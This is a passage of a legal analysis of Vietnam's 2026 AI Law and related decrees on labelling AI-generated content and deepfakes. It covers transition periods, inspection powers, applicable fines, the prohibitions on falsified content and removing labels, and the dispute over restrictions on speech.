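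So labels change belief and sharing, but they also make people doubt accurate content. That is a good reason to exempt translations and spelling corrections, and to word labels precisely. Participants distrusted labelled items because they assumed that AI had written the whole item without human supervision. "AI-generated voice" is therefore better than "made with AI" on an advert whose pictures are real.

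In three experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed 175, 275 and 223 participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. Much of a deepfake's harm may therefore remain even when it carries a visible label. This finding doesn't favour hidden marks, because they give viewers no warning unless a platform displays one.

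Neither study measured label fatigue, which would require following people over weeks or months. Label fatigue is plausible, but it is a better reason to require fewer labels than to hide them. Vietnam already requires fewer labels than China, which requires both visible and hidden labels on all synthetic content.

The groups' request to exempt obvious AI content is more persuasive. Labelling a talking cat informs nobody and may teach people to ignore labels that matter. Much of this content is already outside the duties because it neither confuses people about real events nor imitates a real person. The exemption would mainly help with caricatures and other unrealistic imitations of real people, where the decree's wording is uncertain. South Korea has an exemption of this kind. The EU also has an exception for obvious AI, but it covers only notices that people are interacting with AI. The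 European Commission says that providers should interpret it narrowly because it deprives people of transparency. Vietnam could keep its exemption similarly narrow by limiting it to content that an ordinary viewer would recognise as unreal at first glance.

On who should label, the groups argued that providers and deployers cannot monitor every prompt or know where content will end up. This is a fair point for the provider of an image app with a million customers, but the AI Law does not make that provider label its customers' deepfakes. The argument is less convincing for a deployer, which by definition uses the system itself and usually knows what it made. For content made in stages, the decree already makes whoever releases the content responsible for disclosure, so the groups have most of what they asked for as far as businesses are concerned. They did not get a duty on private individuals,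 which would probably require changing the AI Law itself.

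## Enforcement and the rules on false information

Anyone who puts an AI system into operation after the AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 has to meet the law's duties from the start. Article 35 gives systems that were already running until 1 March 2027 in most fields, and until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. A bank whose chatbot went live in January 2026 therefore has until September 2027 to add the interaction notice. Older systems can keep running in the meantime, but the authority in charge of AI can have a system suspended or shut down if it finds that the system could cause serious harm.

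VCI Legal's statement that the labelling duties had no grace period is right for new systems but doubtful for older ones. Article 35 postpones the obligations of deployers as well as providers, and labelling is one of those obligations. A decree ranks below a law, so Decree 142 could not take away time that the National Assembly had granted. The wording of Article 35 does not distinguish between rebuilding a system and labelling its output, although one could argue that the article exists to spare firms from rebuilding working systems, and that an advertising agency can label a video without touching the generator. An agency with an older generator has a good defence until March 2027, but relying on that defence would be unwise because a label costs so little.

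Article 35 also leaves open whether an old system counts as new when the provider replaces its model, as many providers do several times a year. Article 10 offers a sensible test, since it requires a fresh risk classification when changes create new or higher risks. Under that test, a faster version of the same image app would keep its extra time to comply, but an app that had gained voice cloning would not.

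The US business groups that wrote to the Prime Minister in May wanted a transition period for new systems too. According to BSA's text of the letter, it would run for 18 to 24 months from 1 March 2026, ending between September 2027 and March 2028. The groups pointed out that the law took effect less than three months after its adoption, which left firms with nearly finished products little time to adapt. That complaint was fair in March, but the length they asked for is harder to justify, because most older systems get only 12 months and it is easier to build a notice into a new product than to add one to an old product.

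The groups also asked the government to restore a waiver of administrative penalties for first violations during the transition, which implies that an earlier draft of the decree contained one. A waiver would suit a firm that put its label in the wrong place and moved it when told, but it would be much less suitable for a firm that published a deceptive deepfake, because a single deepfake can do all the damage. Limiting the waiver to harmless breaches that the firm corrects promptly would solve most of this problem.

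### Who checks, and what they can demand

The Ministry of Science and Technology leads supervision nationwide, while other ministries supervise AI in their own fields and provincial People's Committees supervise it in their provinces. Under Article 10, high-risk systems are inspected periodically and when there are signs of a breach. Medium-risk and low-risk systems get lighter checks, based on sampling, reports and complaints. Because these risk classes apply to systems, and a missing deepfake label is a fault in content a deployer has published, most labelling cases will probably begin with a complaint from someone who saw the content.

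Article 28 obliges firms under inspection to hand over technical dossiers, system logs, training data and other information that officials need to find the cause of a violation or decide who is liable. Logs could show, for example, whether a voice agent told callers that it was AI. Officials could check for a machine-readable mark by generating a test picture and running a detector on it, but they would need the provider's help if only the provider can read its watermark.

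Firms may worry most about their training data. Article 15 protects source code, detailed algorithms and model parameters when providers of medium-risk systems account for their work, but it does not mention training data. The main protection for that data is Article 31, which limits requests to what is necessary and proportionate. A demand for a whole training set to investigate a missing caption should fail that test.

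Article 28 also requires the authorities to publish inspection conclusions and penalty decisions in accordance with the law. The national AI portal is one place where they can publish penalties. The ministry opened the portal on 28 August 2026, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). That was almost six months after the AI Law took effect.

Under Article 29, a violation can lead to administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, depending on its seriousness, and anyone who causes damage must also pay compensation. Under a special rule for high-risk systems, if a system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer pays first and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. Ordinary labelling breaches fall under general civil law. A singer whose cloned voice appears in an unlabelled advert would have to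 show that the missing label caused her loss. She would usually have a stronger claim that the brand used her voice without permission, because a label would not have made up for the lack of permission.

### Fines while the AI penalty decree is missing

Article 29 leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have issued a decree on penalties under the AI Law, which would mean there is no set fine for a missing interaction notice, mark or label. This matters because Vietnamese law permits administrative fines only for acts that legislation defines as violations. Until the government issues the decree, the ministry's main tools are inspection, reclassification and suspension.

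When the decree is issued, it should not normally apply to breaches that ended before it took effect. But an unlabelled deepfake that is still online is a continuing breach, because the duty under clause 5 lasts as long as the content is online.

Decree 401/2026, on penalties in the digital technology industry, probably does not cover missing labels on AI-generated content. It takes effect on 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) gives maximum fines of VND 100 million (about $4,000) for individuals and VND 200 million for organisations. The offences it describes include failing to supply information to the industry's database and deliberately helping others to commit acts that the industry's rules prohibit. The AI Law repealed the labelling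 rule in the Digital Technology Industry Law, so a missing label no longer breaches the rules that Decree 401 enforces.

Decree 330/2026 is more useful against deepfakes, though it too is unlikely to penalise a missing label alone. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) does not list the AI Law among the laws it is based on. But a company that clones a customer's face or voice without permission may be misusing personal data, for which the general maximum fine is VND 3 billion (about $119,000), or half that for an individual. For some offences, the authorities can also suspend a social network's licence for up to two years, or order the offender to correct misleading information and apologise publicly. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions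 Decree* (2026) reports that the authorities have one year to act and that the decree has been in force since 19 August.

A separate set of fines for false posts on social media took effect on 1 July. Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news* (2026) does not name the decree that sets them, but it is probably Decree 174/2026. VCI Legal's *Decree No. 174/2026/ND-CP prescribing penalties for administrative violations* describes it as replacing earlier penalties and covering the use of social networks.

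| Conduct | Possible basis | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Missing notice, mark or label, with no other breach | AI penalty decree, apparently not yet issued | None set |
| False or defamatory post that harms a reputation | Social media rules of 1 July 2026 | VND 20–30 million for an individual |
| False post that causes public panic or disrupts economic life | Social media rules of 1 July 2026 | VND 30–50 million for an individual |
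| Cybersecurity offence | Decree 330 | Up to VND 100 million for an individual, 200 million for an organisation |
| Misuse of a person's face or voice as personal data | Decree 330 | Generally up to VND 1.5 billion for an individual, 3 billion for an organisation |

A single deepfake could fall under more than one of these rules. Under Decree 330, officials decide which decree to apply based on the nature of the act. They apply Decree 330 if the offence belongs to cybersecurity or data protection, and another field's decree if the act breaches a duty specific to that field.

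### What Article 7 forbids

The labelling duties bind deployers, but the prohibitions in Article 7 of the AI Law apply to everyone, including people who post for fun. One of them forbids concealing information that must by law be disclosed, and erasing or falsifying mandatory labels. A person who crops the words "AI-generated" off an advert and reposts it breaks this rule.

Screenshots are harder to judge because taking one usually discards a picture's signed metadata, which is arguably mandatory information. The prohibition in VGP's translation does not require intent, so a literal reading would make offenders of millions of people who don't know the metadata exists. It makes more sense to limit the prohibition to people who know about the label or mark and intend to remove it.

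Article 7 also forbids using AI to deceive or manipulate people by imitating real people or events, but only if the deception is intentional and systematic and seriously harms someone's rights or interests. A single prank video would rarely meet these conditions. A gang that phones hundreds of victims and asks for money in the cloned voices of their relatives would meet all of them, and its members would also face prosecution for fraud.

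The prohibition on falsified content is broader. It applies when the content could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety, and its text does not require intent or actual harm. A realistic fake video of a dam collapsing could violate it even if nobody downstream believed the video.

A label does not make any of this lawful, because Article 11 requires disclosure but contains no defence for labelled content that breaks another rule. If a shop publishes a correctly labelled AI video in which a rival pharmacist sells counterfeit medicine, viewers learn from the label that the video is synthetic, but not that the accusation is false. Many will take the video as an illustration of something that happened. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that even viewers who believe the label may think worse of the pharmacist.

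A clear label can still help the person who published the content. It is evidence that they did not mean to deceive, and it sometimes stops the content from conveying anything false.

### False information under Decree 328

The general rules on false information apply regardless of how content is made. The Government of Vietnam's *Quy định phòng, chống tin giả, tin sai sự thật* (2026), or Decree 328, dates from 19 August and cites the AI Law among its legal bases. It defines false information as wholly or partly untrue information that harms security, the country's reputation or image, social order, or the lawful rights and interests of a person or organisation.

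An AI-made picture of a real flood breaches Article 11 if it is published without a label, but with an accurate caption it is not necessarily false information. A genuine photograph of a 2020 flood posted as today's news can be false information, although it needs no AI label.

Under Decree 328, the authorities can attach a warning, such as "TIN GIẢ, TIN SAI SỰ THẬT" (fake news, false information), to content that they judge false. A deepfake could carry both this warning and the deployer's label under the AI Law, which concerns where content came from rather than whether it is true. The decree also provides for officials to publish the identities of those responsible, defined to include anyone who made, posted, stored, shared or commented on the information.

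The decree divides false information into two classes by the harm it causes. The less serious class covers information that affects a narrow area and directly harms a particular person, organisation or agency. The more serious class includes information that affects security, defence or public order on a large scale, or that could incite riots or cause deep public alarm. It also includes information that harms the prestige of the Communist Party and the state, or the honour of their senior leaders.

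Decree 328 also reaches further abroad than the AI Law. It covers foreign individuals and organisations whose involvement in false information affects Vietnamese interests, unless a treaty provides otherwise. Making a deepfake abroad for a foreign audience would not exempt a foreign studio from the decree if the video contained false information and harmed someone in Vietnam, although collecting a fine from the studio could be difficult.

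From 1 July 2027, the Law on Data Security will also ban the misuse of data, algorithms and AI systems to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security, public order or safety, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026). This ban overlaps heavily with Article 7 of the AI Law. The new law's technical requirements, such as security logs for AI systems that plan and decide on their own, apply to systems that process more sensitive data and have little to do with labels.

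### Platforms and newsrooms

A platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes does not normally have to label them, but it may have to take them down. Decree 147/2024, on internet services, required platforms to remove unlawful content within 24 hours of an official request. Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Public Security proposed the same 24-hour limit for cross-border services in May 2026. The ministry also proposed requiring platforms to verify their users and making the administrators of social media groups responsible for reviewing posts. The final rules may differ from these proposals.

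The legal basis for online content control also changed on 1 July 2026, when a new Cybersecurity Law replaced the 2018 law, according to *Cybersecurity Law 116/2025/QH15*, a page by the Vietnamese technology company VNETWORK. The government issued detailed rules for the new law in Decree 333, *Quy định chi tiết một số điều và biện pháp thi hành* (2026), on the same day as Decrees 328 and 330. Older guides to platforms' duties in Vietnam may therefore be out of date.

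Since 1 July, Decree 237/2026 has also required news organisations to label AI-made or AI-edited content that could mislead audiences about whether events or people are real (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July*, 2026). The rule covers text as well as images, audio and video. A newspaper that publishes a misleading AI-written account of a real meeting must therefore label it, whereas the AI Law would require only a public notice. One clear line at the top of the article could meet both requirements.

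### How the fines reach private posters

Police already fine ordinary users for sharing false information. Lao Động's *Providing and sharing false information on social networks is fined* mentions a case from Nghệ An province in which a man had to pay VND 7.5 million (about $300). Decree 15/2020 set a range of VND 5–10 million for individuals before the July increase, and the minimum is now VND 20 million. The article does not mention AI, but the offence was sharing false information, regardless of how it was made.

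Suppose the man had instead used an image app to make a picture of a local bridge collapsing and posted it as news. The police would ask whether the post was false and what harm it did. The fine would be VND 20–30 million if the post damaged the reputation of the firm that built the bridge, and VND 30–50 million if it caused public panic. A friend who shared the picture as news could face the same fine, because the rules cover sharing as well as posting.

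He would have a good defence if the post stated prominently that the picture was AI-made and that the bridge was still standing, since it would then contain no false claim. Adding the words "made with AI" would not give him that defence if the caption still said the bridge had fallen. Private individuals who post realistic pictures so have a practical reason to label them, even though the AI Law does not require them to.

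### The dispute over speech

The government argues that these rules are needed because AI has made convincing fakes common and older laws did not deal with them well. Discussing the draft decrees in May, Lieutenant Colonel Triệu Mạnh Tùng said that people increasingly used deepfakes to spread false news and that existing provisions did not effectively punish unauthorised use of the technology, Việt Nam News reported. The argument is strong for voice-cloning fraud and fake disaster footage, where victims can lose their savings or flee a danger that does not exist. Removal orders also need to be carried out quickly, because one that takes a week does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sex video.

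Critics worry that the same rules restrict lawful speech. The Vietnamese's *25 Million Đồng Fine and Permanent Deletion for Posting Surveillance Footage* (2026) objects that Decree 330 allows people to disclose certain recorded data only when an authority requests it in writing, with no exception for journalism or the public interest. Although this complaint concerns genuine recordings and is not evidence of how officials treat AI content, it does show that the government was willing to restrict publishing broadly without protecting reporters.

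The wording of Decree 328 gives critics a stronger argument. Information that is partly true can count as false if it harms the country's image, and the definition has no exception for satire, opinion or honest mistakes. The decree requires authorities to respect lawful rights and interests, but that general principle gives a cartoonist little protection. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which Vietnam is a party, allows necessary restrictions to protect other people's reputations, national security and public order, but does not list a country's image as a ground for restriction.

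Removal deadlines make the problem worse. With 24 hours to decide, most platforms will delete a lawful post rather than ignore an official request, because ignoring the request risks a penalty and deleting the post usually risks only a complaint from the user.

The labelling duties restrict speech much less, because a deployer can publish almost anything that was already lawful as long as it adds a line of text. But complying with them gives little protection. A comedy channel that makes a deepfake of a minister and labels it exactly as clause 4 requires could still be accused of harming a senior leader's honour, which Decree 328 places in its most serious class. An express exception for clearly labelled satire would protect the channel without helping fraudsters, because a label would reveal their deception.
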